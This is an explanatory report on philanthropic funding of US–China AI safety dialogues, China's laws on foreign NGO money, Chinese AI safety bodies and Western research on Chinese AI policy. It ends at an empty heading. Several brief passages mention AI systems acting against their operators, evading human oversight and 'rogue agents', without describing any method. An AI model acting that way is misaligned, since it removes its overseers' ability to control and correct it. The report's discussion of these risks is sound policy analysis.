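# Philanthropic Funding for US–China AI Safety Dialogues and Research on Chinese AI Policy

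## Unofficial diplomacy, and the funders of AI safety work

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence. Officials in both countries worry about what the technology might do, but the two governments have seldom discussed it. Private experts from the two countries have met far more often, usually in a third country and out of public view, and foundations have paid for many of these meetings. Foundations also support organisations that connect Chinese and Western AI researchers, and Western scholars who study how China governs AI. The sums are small compared with what the AI industry spends, and much of the money is hard to trace.

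The US and Chinese governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 (Xu and Sun, 2024, *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*). In September 2026, Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it remarkable that more than two years had passed since then, although President Trump and President Xi had agreed in May to start a new dialogue. Xiao is deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing and takes part in unofficial meetings.

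### Official and unofficial talks

People who organise such meetings now sort them into three "tracks" according to who attends. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the phrase "Track Two" in 1981 for unofficial contact between members of hostile groups or nations.

Track 1 diplomacy means talks between governments, such as the 2024 Geneva meeting. In Track 1.5, serving officials join private experts but take part in a personal capacity. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's primer *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained* gives the example of the China–U.S. Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue, which two American think tanks ran in turn from 2004 to 2019. Active military officers discussed nuclear weapons there with retired officials and scholars. Track 2 includes no serving officials. The talks behind the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began as Track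 2 and had become Track 1 by the time they ended.

The boundaries between these categories are unclear. Some writers also count a meeting as Track 1.5 when the private participants have something close to instructions from their governments, and outsiders can rarely tell whether they do. Johnny Walsh of the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) adds that the kinds of academic exchange that have always taken place are now often called Track II. So the label alone is weak evidence that a meeting had anything to do with policy.

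Governments tolerate private citizens discussing security policy with a rival mostly because the talks commit them to nothing. Jennifer Staats, also of USIP, describes how officials at a Track 1.5 meeting can float a "trial balloon", hear how the other side reacts, and revise or drop the idea before it enters the formal process. Track II talks are even easier to disown because no officials take part. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast, the former US official R. David Edelman says that governments have "total deniability" about what comes out of them, and can pick up some of it or walk away. Edelman belongs to the American team in a dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

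He also gives the more mundane reason that officials don't have time to sit through a hundred hours of discussion or write a fifty-page study of every question, so they rely on outsiders who do. An unofficial channel also stays open when the official one closes. *Track I.5 & Track II Diplomacy*, from the National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP), cites former defense secretary William Perry's view that the purpose of Track II was to fill the gap in official dialogue. On AI, that gap lasted for most of the period when the technology changed fastest.

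Deniability makes the results of these talks harder to judge, because a government that adopts an idea from a private meeting has little reason to say where the idea came from. USIP's staff say the talks work best with some route into official policy, such as a confidential briefing or a memo, and Walsh concedes that there are almost always limits to what they can achieve before governments take over. NTI, USIP and Brookings have all run or supported such dialogues, so their accounts lean towards the successes.

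The success that scientists mention most is the Pugwash Conference. After Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell issued a manifesto on the danger of nuclear weapons in 1955, about thirty scientists from East and West met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels credits later meetings with influencing several arms control agreements, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty. He presents the meetings as a precedent for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of Chinese and Western scientists that began in 2023.

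### The dangers under discussion

The AI meetings repeatedly discuss a few dangers that neither country can stop at its border. Loss of control means an advanced AI system acting against its operators' wishes without their being able to stop it. Misuse means people deliberately using AI to do harm, such as developing a pathogen or breaking into the software behind a hospital, a dam or an electrical grid. A military accident here means an AI-enabled weapon or command system setting off an escalation that neither side intended.

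*Topics for Track IIs*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports significant concern in both countries about severe accidents and misuse. Its proposed discussion topics include tests for abilities that could help an AI system evade human oversight. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published shortly before the Geneva talks of 2024, puts military escalation and attacks on infrastructure first. Misuse is probably the easiest of these subjects to discuss. Edelman says both countries fear these capabilities in the hands of non-state groups, a scenario in which neither government has to accuse the other of anything. He says the talks are based on mutual interest and acknowledges that there is no mutual trust.

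### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, a leading donor to AI safety work, was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). For most of its life it worked much like an outsourced staff for Good Ventures, and it said the new name reflected that it now advises many donors. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied more than $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025 as of November, according to Coefficient Giving (2025).

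Most of its money goes to causes unrelated to China, such as global health, scientific research, farm animal welfare and housing policy. A November 2025 press release put its total since 2014 at more than $4 billion. Less than a year later, TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* put the total at about $7 billion, with some $2 billion expected for 2026 alone. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the earlier one was a very loose minimum. Its AI safety grants can be large. One grant to Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep AI systems under control, was $36,566,000, about thirty times the amount Open Philanthropy recorded giving to the non-profit that runs IDAIS.

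The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls itself a "virtual fund" because it gathers and ranks applications so that wealthy donors can decide where to give. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, has been the donor behind it from the start. It focuses on the long-term survival of humanity, and especially on AI risk. In its main procedure, each assessor on a panel provides a curve for every applicant, showing how much good a further dollar would do at each level of funding. The donor provides curves of the same form to show how far he wants to defer to each assessor. Software turns these curves into recommended amounts, which the donor can adjust. The fund reports that its totals grew from $19.86 million in the 2024 round to $34.92 million in 2025 and $63.64 million in the main round of 2026. The 2026 list names Moskovitz alongside Tallinn as the source of many grants, including one to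 the Oxford China Policy Lab, so two of the main pools of AI safety money now partly overlap.

Tallinn also gives through an Initiative Committee, which does not take applications. Tallinn, two advisers and two to five anonymous voters choose the recipients and approach them.

The other four foundations come from outside the AI safety world, although the David and Lucile Packard Foundation has moved some way into it. Packard gives mainly to conservation, reproductive health, and children and families, but it also joined Tallinn and several AI companies in backing a research fund of more than $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The Ford Foundation gives mainly to work against inequality and has a long history of grants in China. The Berggruen Institute is both a think tank and a funder. It supports work on philosophy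 and systems of government, and its co-founder Gardels edits the magazine *Noema*. Minderoo, an Australian foundation, spends most of its money on the oceans and on social causes. Its founder, the mining billionaire Andrew Forrest, has spoken at an event about the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, which China Daily covered.

Berggruen and Minderoo paid for that dialogue, which is about AI in national security. Coefficient Giving, Tallinn and Packard have paid for the scientists' meetings. Six funders are too few to establish a pattern, but donors with a background in AI safety seem to have focused their funding on scientists and advanced AI, and left military questions to others.

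### From grant to public record

A dialogue costs little compared with laboratory research. Most of the money goes to ordinary expenses such as flights, hotels, interpreters, a venue in a country that both sides accept, and staff who spend months on invitations and agendas. Research between meetings also costs money. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams, for example, compiled a glossary that compares how the two governments define military AI terms. Outsiders nearly always have to infer how a grant is divided among these items, because funders publish its total and purpose but not a budget. Many grants are for "general support", which lets the recipient decide how to spend the money.

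The length of grants also matters. The Packard Foundation's two grants for IDAIS run for twelve months each, but USIP considers trust built among the same people over years one of the main benefits of Track II. An organiser with one-year funding has to promise continuity before having the money to provide it.

The easiest place to find a grant is the funder's own database. Open Philanthropy's database gave each grant's title, recipient, focus area, amount and date, often with a sentence or two of description. The entries for the Safe AI Forum, the non-profit behind IDAIS, show how much that leaves out. They come from Open Philanthropy, the Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, and two separate lists of Tallinn's giving: the Initiative Committee's list and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

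| Source of the money | Amount | Recipient on paper | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn, Initiative Committee (Survival and Flourishing Fund) | $500,000 (2024) | Safe Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute | General support of IDAIS |
| Tallinn, main procedure (Survival and Flourishing Fund) | $580,000 (2024) | FAR AI, Inc. | General support of Safe AI Forum |
| Open Philanthropy | $1,167,513 (two grants) | Safe AI Forum | Its work on AI policy |
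| Packard Foundation | $300,000 (2025) | SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute | The dialogues |
| Packard Foundation | $150,000 (2026) | SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute | Core support for the dialogues, with scientists "from around the world" |

These entries total about $2.7 million. None contains the word "China", so a database search for it would miss them all. The Open Philanthropy entry does not mention a dialogue either, so counting its full amount as funding for US–China contact is a guess. One of Tallinn's two contributions is recorded as going to FAR.AI, the research organisation that incubated the Safe AI Forum, so a search for the Forum as recipient would also miss it.

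A listed amount may also differ from what the recipient gets. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* recommends $719,000 for the Oxford China Policy Lab, payable through a Californian charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Of this, $239,000 is a matching pledge, which Tallinn owes only if other donors give first. The fund warns that some recommendations may never become grants.

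Tax filings are a slower way to check grants. A private foundation in the United States must file an annual return listing the recipient, amount and purpose of each grant. Anyone can read the return, but often only a year or more after the money has moved. Each legal entity files separately, and one funder may use several. InfluenceWatch, a partisan watchdog site that also catalogues Moskovitz and Tuna's large gifts to Democratic campaigns, distinguishes Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy, a separate Open Philanthropy Project Fund and a political arm. The Survival and Flourishing Fund keeps its account at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a charity that pools money from many donors and does not have to name them publicly. Grants from the Initiative Committee pass through a company, and companies generally do not publish lists of their gifts.

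Berggruen and Minderoo are publicly known to have funded the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue because Brookings named them in a brief acknowledgement in 2024, without giving amounts or dates. The page for its 2026 podcast on the same dialogue has only the standard statement that a diverse array of funders supports the institution, so it is unclear whether the two foundations were still funding the dialogue by then.

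Coefficient Giving's record has become harder to use since the organisation changed its name. Its communications director explains in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that each fund now has a page of featured grants, replacing the central database, and lists the contributing donors who agree to be named. In its early years, the organisation also published notes of nearly every conversation its staff had with experts, which she says it stopped doing as it grew. Large grants still become public, as Redwood's did. But the featured lists are selective, so a grant's absence from them is weaker evidence that it was never made than its absence from the old database was.

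Political attacks on funders of contact with China grew from 2023 and gave donors and recipients another reason to keep grant descriptions vague, though nobody has shown that this explains any particular short entry. Some recipients do not name any of their funders, so a gift to one of them becomes public only if the donor reports it.

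## China's rules on foreign money and its AI safety organisations, from 2016

None of the AI grants described so far went to an organisation in China. A foreign foundation that wants to fund AI safety work there has to deal with two laws passed in the spring of 2016. The Charity Law regulates Chinese charities, and the Overseas NGO Law regulates foreign non-profits and their money.

*Enforcing Boundaries*, an academic study of the Overseas NGO Law, describes how international groups brought money and management skills to China's young non-profit sector from the early 1990s, when hardly any law applied to them. The one relevant text required foreign foundations to register with the Ministry of Civil Affairs. Shieh (2018), in *The Chinese State and Overseas NGOs*, calls the new law a dramatic shift away from that ambiguity.

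### From the foundation to the recipient

The National People's Congress' *Charity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), which amends the 2016 text, requires a charity to register with a civil affairs department and report to it every year on donations, spending, staff pay and cooperation with overseas organisations or individuals. Once registered, a charity may ask its sponsors and council members for money, but it must wait a year before applying for the separate certificate it needs to appeal to the general public. These rules do not rule out AI safety work, since the law lists developing science as a charitable purpose.

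Article 4 of the Charity Law places charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party. This clause was not in the 2016 text. The National People's Congress (2023) added it by a decision of 29 December 2023, which took effect in September 2024. It makes clear to charities and to the officials who register them that the Party ultimately decides which causes are worthy, though it bans no particular activity. An official probably sees more risk in approving a group with an unfamiliar purpose than in rejecting it.

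Foreign money falls under the stricter of the two laws. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, was its principal drafter, according to the legislative history in NPC Observer's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Managing the Activities*. The legislature's standing committee passed the law by 147 votes to one, with one abstention.

A foundation in California that wants to give $200,000 to a Beijing non-profit for research on loss of control would fall under the National People's Congress' Overseas NGO Law (2016), which counts foundations and think tanks as overseas NGOs. Under Article 9, the foundation must register an office or file the project with the police as a "temporary activity" before it acts in mainland China or pays anyone there to act on its behalf. If the foundation does neither, Article 32 also makes it illegal for the non-profit to take the money.

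Opening an office is the harder option. The foundation must have been active outside China for more than two years, which excludes the many new organisations in AI safety. Before applying to the police, it needs the consent of a Chinese body from an official list, which then supervises its work. The application must include proof of premises, evidence of where the foundation's funds come from, and the CV and criminal record check of the person who will run the office. The police have 60 days to decide. Once registered, the office must submit a plan of projects and spending every year, followed by an audited report and an inspection.

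The foundation could instead file a temporary activity with a Chinese partner. The partner must be a state organ, a "people's organisation", a public institution or a social organisation, so a company does not qualify. The partner obtains whatever approvals its own superiors require. At least 15 days before the activity starts, it gives the police the written agreement and details of the purpose, place, dates and source of funds. The $200,000 must then pass through the partner's bank account and be accounted for separately. Both parties report to the police within 30 days of the activity's end.

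During a project, the police may also question staff, enter premises, copy documents, seize property and examine bank accounts, and they can ask a court to freeze an account. Article 5 forbids overseas NGOs from financing "political activities" but does not define the term. Research on testing AI models fits under science, which Article 3 expressly permits. A report urging Beijing to license its AI laboratories could count as either science or politics, and the foundation would find out which only from the police.

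Even Chinese organisations with their paperwork in order must report their international contacts and seek approval for foreign visits, joint projects and donations, according to the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL).

Some foreign funders still make legal grants in China. The Ford Foundation, which has long had an office in Beijing, has funded a consultancy there. But for a funder with no office or partner in China, it is simplest to keep the money outside the mainland and pay for flights and hotels in a third country. This is probably one reason, besides neutrality, why so many dialogues are held elsewhere.

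### The size of the gap

Shawn Shieh also found that after 2016 many Chinese non-profits went from receiving 80–90% of their funding from abroad to receiving 80–90% from domestic sources, according to an October 2026 essay by Nick Corvino in ChinaTalk, an American newsletter on China and technology. The finding as cited doesn't specify what share of the sector this was, and timing alone can't show how much of the change the law caused. Domestic charity had been expanding fast since the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, so some groups would have found Chinese donors anyway. Still, a reversal of that size seems unlikely without the law.

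Chinese donors have not filled the gap in AI safety funding. ChinaTalk puts donations to Chinese charitable organisations at roughly $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States, or 27 times as much. Greater private wealth in the United States explains only part of the difference. American billionaires own $8.4 trillion, less than four times the $2.2 trillion that Chinese billionaires own, according to Forbes figures that Corvino cites.

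Chinese donations also come mainly from companies, which supplied 77% of the total that year, while individuals supplied 22%. In the United States, individuals gave 67% and corporations 7%. Western AI safety funding started with a few rich people with unusual views about the future, including Tallinn and Moskovitz. A corporate donations committee is less likely to fund work based on such views, and most Chinese donations go to health and education.

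Corvino's own estimate of Western philanthropy for AI safety is $250–600 million a year. At least the low end looks believable from a rough comparison with the grants already described. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round of 2026 came to more than $60 million, and Coefficient Giving is a far larger donor. Corvino expects the total to go well beyond $1 billion in 2027, after companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have gone public.

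Corvino has no matching number for China, only the judgement that independent AI safety there has "basically no money". EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) objects that the available figures do not show what independent groups receive. EconoTimes is a minor news site, but the objection is fair. The article also cites an estimate by Tsinghua University's philanthropy institute and a data firm that scientific research of all kinds received 14.6 billion yuan (about $2 billion) in donations in 2023. That is several times Corvino's figure for all Western AI safety giving. Chinese donors evidently can pay for research, but it is unclear why so little of their money seems to reach AI safety.

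### Money or belief

According to ChinaTalk, the bottleneck is "not ideological but material". Corvino met ambitious people in Beijing who would have loved to work on AI safety full-time, but they had nowhere to do it outside a badly funded PhD or a handful of posts. In San Francisco or London, they could have joined a small non-profit and spent years on an idea that no government cared about.

That evidence comes only from the people one man knows, but other evidence supports it. Concordia AI, a Beijing group described below, counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025. Of the 28 research groups it considers most important, 20 are at universities. So Chinese researchers do choose these problems where an institution already pays their salaries.

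Companies also do safety work when customers will pay for it. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes the market that has grown around a state filing system. Providers of any generative AI service that could sway public opinion must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch, and companies have made more than 6,000 filings. Online vendors quoted 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) to prepare the paperwork. More serious firms such as RealAI sell attack testing and monitoring and also publish research, some of it on loss of control.

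Most of this market, though, exists to stop models from discussing Tiananmen or Taiwanese independence. Each filing must include a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms. Regulators have rarely asked about weapons or systems that escape control, so firms have little reason to pay for work on either.

A lack of charitable donations cannot explain why China's big AI companies publish so few safety results, because Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can afford to test their models and publish what they find. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 of them, or 3.6%, had a published safety result for that specific model, and nine had one at or before launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. These figures measure disclosure,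 and the companies may have tested more models in private. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable American figure.

Some people in China are openly hostile to those who warn of AI risk. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote a blog post that compared Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* found the reaction in Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supportive, with some commenters dismissing talk of major AI risks as alarmism. Yet Liu also fears a future in which a few companies hoard AI, and he says he works on it only because others would carry on without him. Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium, says in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes AI risk seriously but rejects the premise that its own progress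 is the problem.

Corvino remarks that one or two Chinese billionaires "getting really into AI safety" could finance a whole field. If so, the beliefs of a very small number of rich people are part of the bottleneck. The Charity Law would make it awkward for them to found an independent institute, but it would not stop them from endowing a university laboratory. Corvino's argument is strongest as an explanation of why China has so few independent safety organisations. It explains much less about why companies publish so little, or why warnings from American laboratories are so distrusted.

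### Concordia AI

Concordia AI is probably the independent Chinese group best known to foreigners in the field. It calls itself a social enterprise. Chinese national law has no such category, and organisations that use the label may be registered as companies or non-profits. The difference matters to a foreign funder because a company can sell research and advice abroad as ordinary trade, but cannot serve as the Chinese partner for a temporary activity under the Overseas NGO Law. If a company's client is really a foundation paying for its own programme, the police could treat the contract as a grant.

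Concordia's income is hard to establish, and any guess about its budget would be unreliable, because figures are lacking on what China's independent safety organisations receive. ChinaTalk describes these organisations as generally thinly staffed or financially opaque.

Concordia's work is much easier to see. It publishes regular reports in English on the state of AI safety in China and maintains the database behind the paper counts above. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) credit Concordia with convening safety discussions in China. They also note that Concordia staff member Kwan Yee Ng helped write the International AI Safety Report, the scientific assessment that the British government commissioned after its 2023 summit.

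In July 2025 Concordia and Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced, or "frontier", AI models. The researchers applied it to existing models using Inspect, testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute, according to ZDNet Korea (2025). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the Shanghai laboratory's results showed that Chinese risk assessment was moving closer to British and American practice in both the risks it studied and its methods.

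Foreign readers rely heavily on Concordia for information about AI safety in China. Concordia exists to promote the field there, so it has an interest in showing that the field is growing. Its paper counts may well be sound, but few outsiders can repeat them.

### The state-backed laboratories

The larger organisations belong to the state or depend on it. Corvino points out that none of them works mainly on safety, so safety work competes with their other work for staff and computing power.

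The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) trains its own models, including Emu3.5, and runs safety evaluations, but it is relevant here mainly as a host of meetings. It helped host the scientists' IDAIS meeting in Beijing, and its 2024 conference included a safety panel with Chinese and Western researchers. The US government has since added it to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to it.

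Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest to specialising in safety. It has a programme for safe and trustworthy AI, co-wrote about a tenth of the papers in Concordia's database, and released a safety platform called Shu'an in 2026. It also builds the InternLM family of models. Its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs the AI safety working group of TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. ChinaTalk calls that group arguably the most consequential AI safety body in China. A Western foundation that brings Zhou to a meeting therefore reaches someone who helps write the standards, which it would be unlikely to do by inviting someone from a small non-profit.

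The Overseas NGO Law also pushes foreign funders towards public institutions, which are among the partners it accepts. A university or state institute has legal status, a bank account and superiors who can approve a visit. Foreign funders therefore tend to deal with people the state already trusts. These people have better access to officials but are less free to pursue questions that officials dislike.

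### CnAISDA

Many of these institutions came together in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues traced its origins through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents.

They found that the idea grew out of contact with foreigners. A small group of Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic AI risks since the late 2010s. In 2023 several prominent Chinese figures signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction, and China sent a delegation to the British summit at Bletchley Park, where Britain and the United States announced the first two safety institutes. At BAAI's conference in June 2024 the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject, and several Chinese panellists were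 enthusiastic about an institute of their own. The following month the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic policy, made an AI safety supervision system one of its goals.

Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up rival bodies, and websites appeared that claimed to represent the Chinese institute. In September 2024 Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". A coalition eventually launched at an event alongside the Paris AI summit, so the government did not have to choose between the rival groups. The coalition is centred on Tsinghua University, where it has its address and telephone number. Other members include BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry.

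Singer and colleagues conclude that the association mainly represents China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not test models itself, although several of its members do. They found its leaders' claim of government support credible, but the exact relationship is unclear. They suspect that Beijing backs the association more because it wants to be included in international discussions than because it worries about catastrophe.

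Later reporting supports that reading. Eight months after its launch, CnAISDA still had no staff or budget of its own and no official website in Chinese, according to an *AI Frontiers* analysis reported by ZDNet Korea. Seventeen Chinese companies had signed safety commitments in December 2024, and the association presented a renewed version under its own name. The analysis found that none of the signatories had carried out the commitments and that DeepSeek was no longer among the signatories of the renewed version.

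Foundations can use CnAISDA to identify the right people, but it has almost nothing for them to fund. Its example suggests that international contact can change institutions in China. It is much less clear that privately funded dialogues played a part, because the turning points in the Carnegie account include a government summit and a Party meeting, and the same few scientists attended nearly everything.

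### Working from Singapore

Some organisers have tried to avoid the mainland's rules by basing themselves in Singapore, which has good relations with both China and the United States. A non-profit there can take American grants and host Chinese visitors without registering with the Chinese police. AI Governance Exchange, one project that took this approach, sought seed money on Manifund, a website where donors back small projects directly.

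The arrangement no longer helps if the group holds a workshop in Shanghai or pays a researcher there to carry out its work, because it then counts as an overseas NGO like any other. For events in Singapore, Chinese guests still have to be able to leave China.

### Limits on travel and disclosure

China has for years restricted foreign travel by prominent university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state firms. In 2026 it extended these restrictions to private AI companies. According to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in the Straits Times from May, government agencies began telling selected founders, researchers and executives at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek that they needed approval before going abroad. Some engineers previously had to report their trips but did not need permission. Officials choose people by their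 importance to the country, whatever their rank or employer. A year earlier, officials had advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States, according to the *Wall Street Journal*.

By September the requirement also covered some spouses and children, even for short trips, according to a Bloomberg report that The Business Times carried as *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed people, and the industry ministry did not respond to questions. The motive seems to be fear of losing technology and talent. That fear grew after Meta bought Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, for $2 billion. Beijing then ordered Meta to unwind the deal, which suggests that moving to Singapore may not put a group beyond China's reach.

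On 15 September 2026 China brought in a separate, public set of rules imposing exit bans on citizens it considers a danger to its industrial or technological security, according to *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express. The wording is broad enough to worry an engineer who plans to discuss the weaknesses of a company's model with foreigners.

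Secrecy law limits what Chinese participants can say at dialogues. The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, also requires state bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not classified but could do harm if leaked. A scientist from a state-backed laboratory is safest discussing only published results, which makes private meetings less useful.

None of these measures is publicly known to have stopped a dialogue on AI safety, but a refused permit would look to outsiders like a scheduling conflict. The regular Chinese participants are mostly professors and retired officials, many of whom needed approval to travel long before 2026. The new curbs fall on company engineers, who know the most about the newest models and whom organisers would most like to add.

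Foreigners could still visit Chinese AI companies. In May 2026, the month of Bloomberg's first report, a group of American and British AI experts and writers spent nine days visiting DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Moonshot and others. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, by one of the visitors, reports that technicians were eager to exchange technical knowledge. An unnamed Chinese source told *The Beijing News* that the visit was also a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas.

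## Grants for Western research on Chinese AI policy, from 2018

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Foreigners soon began arguing about Chinese AI policy, often without having seen what the government had published. Over the next few years several foundations began funding people who could read these documents. Some grants were explicitly for work on China. The largest went to think tanks that also study many other subjects, so the total spent on Chinese AI policy is unknown.

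### Ding's index of AI potential

Jeffrey Ding was a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), he used his own translations of Chinese texts to argue against four common beliefs: that China's AI planning began with the 2017 plan, that Beijing directs everything from above, that China is winning an AI arms race, and that hardly anyone in China discusses AI safety.

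On safety, he found a book from the research institute of Tencent, the Chinese internet company, that called for "strong regulations" on AI. He also found very little contact between Chinese and Western researchers. Of more than 150 people at a 2017 conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar, California, one worked at a Chinese institution. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had funded 37 AI safety researchers, and none of their work took place at a Chinese institution.

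To check whether China was winning, Ding built an "AI Potential Index", the simple average of a country's scores for chips, data, research and companies. Each score was the country's share of the world total on a proxy statistic, or the average of its shares where he had several statistics. A country that controlled all AI technology would score 100. China scored 5.8 for chips because it made 4% of the world's semiconductors and its makers of FPGAs, a type of reprogrammable chip, had 7.6% of the funding for such firms.

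| Input | Statistics used | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Semiconductor production; funding of FPGA makers | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research | AI experts; presentations at a leading conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Companies | Number of AI companies; investment in 2012–2016; start-up funding in 2017 | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Index | Average of the four | 17 | 33 |

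China led only in data. Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of the Chinese search company Baidu, thought this lead would outweigh everything else. Ding calculated that data would have to count more than four times as much as each other input for the two countries to draw level. His figures give a slightly higher threshold. If data is weighted *w* and each other input is weighted one, China's total is 20*w* + 48.5 and the American total is 5.5*w* + 124.6, which are equal when *w* is about 5.2.

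The data score is also the weakest number in the table. Ding had forecasts of China's share of the world's data but no matching American figure, so he counted mobile phone users, which mostly measures population. The company score is unstable because funding shares changed sharply between years. Chinese start-ups received 48% of the world's AI start-up funding in 2017 but only 11.3% in 2016, and using the 2016 figure would cut China's index score to 14. Another estimate of total AI investment that Ding cites would raise it to 19 and leave the American score at 33. So "about half" remains fairly accurate, at least for the period the data cover, which ends in 2017.

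Ding's index measures shares of the world's chips, experts, phone users and money, but Axios' *Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says* (2018) treated it as a measure of quality. Ding had invited this reading by writing that China's AI "capabilities" were about half of America's. He has since moved away from counting inputs. In his testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), he argued for judging a country by its "diffusion capacity", meaning how widely its economy takes up a technology. By that standard, he said, China was far from being a science and technology superpower.

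It is unclear who paid for the 2018 report. Ding names no funder in the acknowledgements but thanks Luke Muehlhauser and Helen Toner. Muehlhauser worked at Open Philanthropy, where he later investigated the grant that founded a large research centre at Georgetown University. Toner had also worked at Open Philanthropy before studying Chinese AI in Beijing as a GovAI affiliate, and then joined the Georgetown centre's founding team.

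### The translators

Ding also writes ChinAI, a roughly weekly newsletter of translations from Chinese. Everyone gets the same content, but readers can choose to pay, so the newsletter does not depend on a foundation.

In the ChinAI issue *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, Ding translated part of a report, chosen by reader vote, from a research academy under China's industry ministry. When the academy's safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for AI models, began in April 2024, it covered subjects such as "appeal for power". A year later, its quarterly update gave results only for hallucination (models making things up), a change that a count of Chinese safety benchmarks would not reveal.

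DigiChina, which began in 2017 at the think tank New America and later moved to Stanford University, translates laws, plans and speeches and publishes expert commentary on them. The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative, a fund linked to Harvard and MIT, gave the project its first known AI grant, of $250,000, in 2018. Hwang announced the grant in *AI Initiative Supporting Project to Translate and Contextualize Chinese AI Policy*, complaining that international discussion of China's AI policies often took place "in a vacuum". The money was meant to expand DigiChina's archive of translations, which were free to use and partly produced by volunteers.

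The Ford Foundation followed with $350,000 of core support for July 2020 to June 2022. Both grants were entirely for work on China, which is unusual in this field. In November 2024 Ford approved another $485,000 for Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, to encourage "better-informed policy positions" on advanced technology in China. DigiChina's editor, Graham Webster, works at that centre, but Ford does not mention DigiChina, so the project's share of the grant is unknown.

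### The Georgetown centre

Far more money went to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* confirms a founding grant of $55 million over five years, made in January 2019. Two general support grants followed in 2021, of $8 million and $38.92 million, bringing the total to $101.9 million. The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, reported the last grant as $42 million without explaining the difference. Three Hewlett Foundation grants, the first recorded in *Georgetown University* and the others made in 2022 and 2024, add about $5.3 million, most of it for a programme on AI and cybersecurity.

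None of these grants was specifically for research on China, and the share spent on it is unknown, but China was clearly a priority. Besides Toner, the founding team included William Hannas, who had been the main analyst of Chinese science and technology at the CIA's unit for public sources. The centre also translates Chinese documents into English, including a set of official ethical norms for AI from 2021, a state science foundation's guide for grant applicants, and an early draft of China's security standard for generative AI. The cost of the translation programme is not public.

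In explaining the founding grant, Open Philanthropy said it believed that American national security officials were often too focused on technological superiority, and that pursuing it single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races much more likely. It thought better-informed officials might avoid this, but worried that drawing attention to AI as a security issue could lead to premature regulation.

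### Correcting the $70 billion figure

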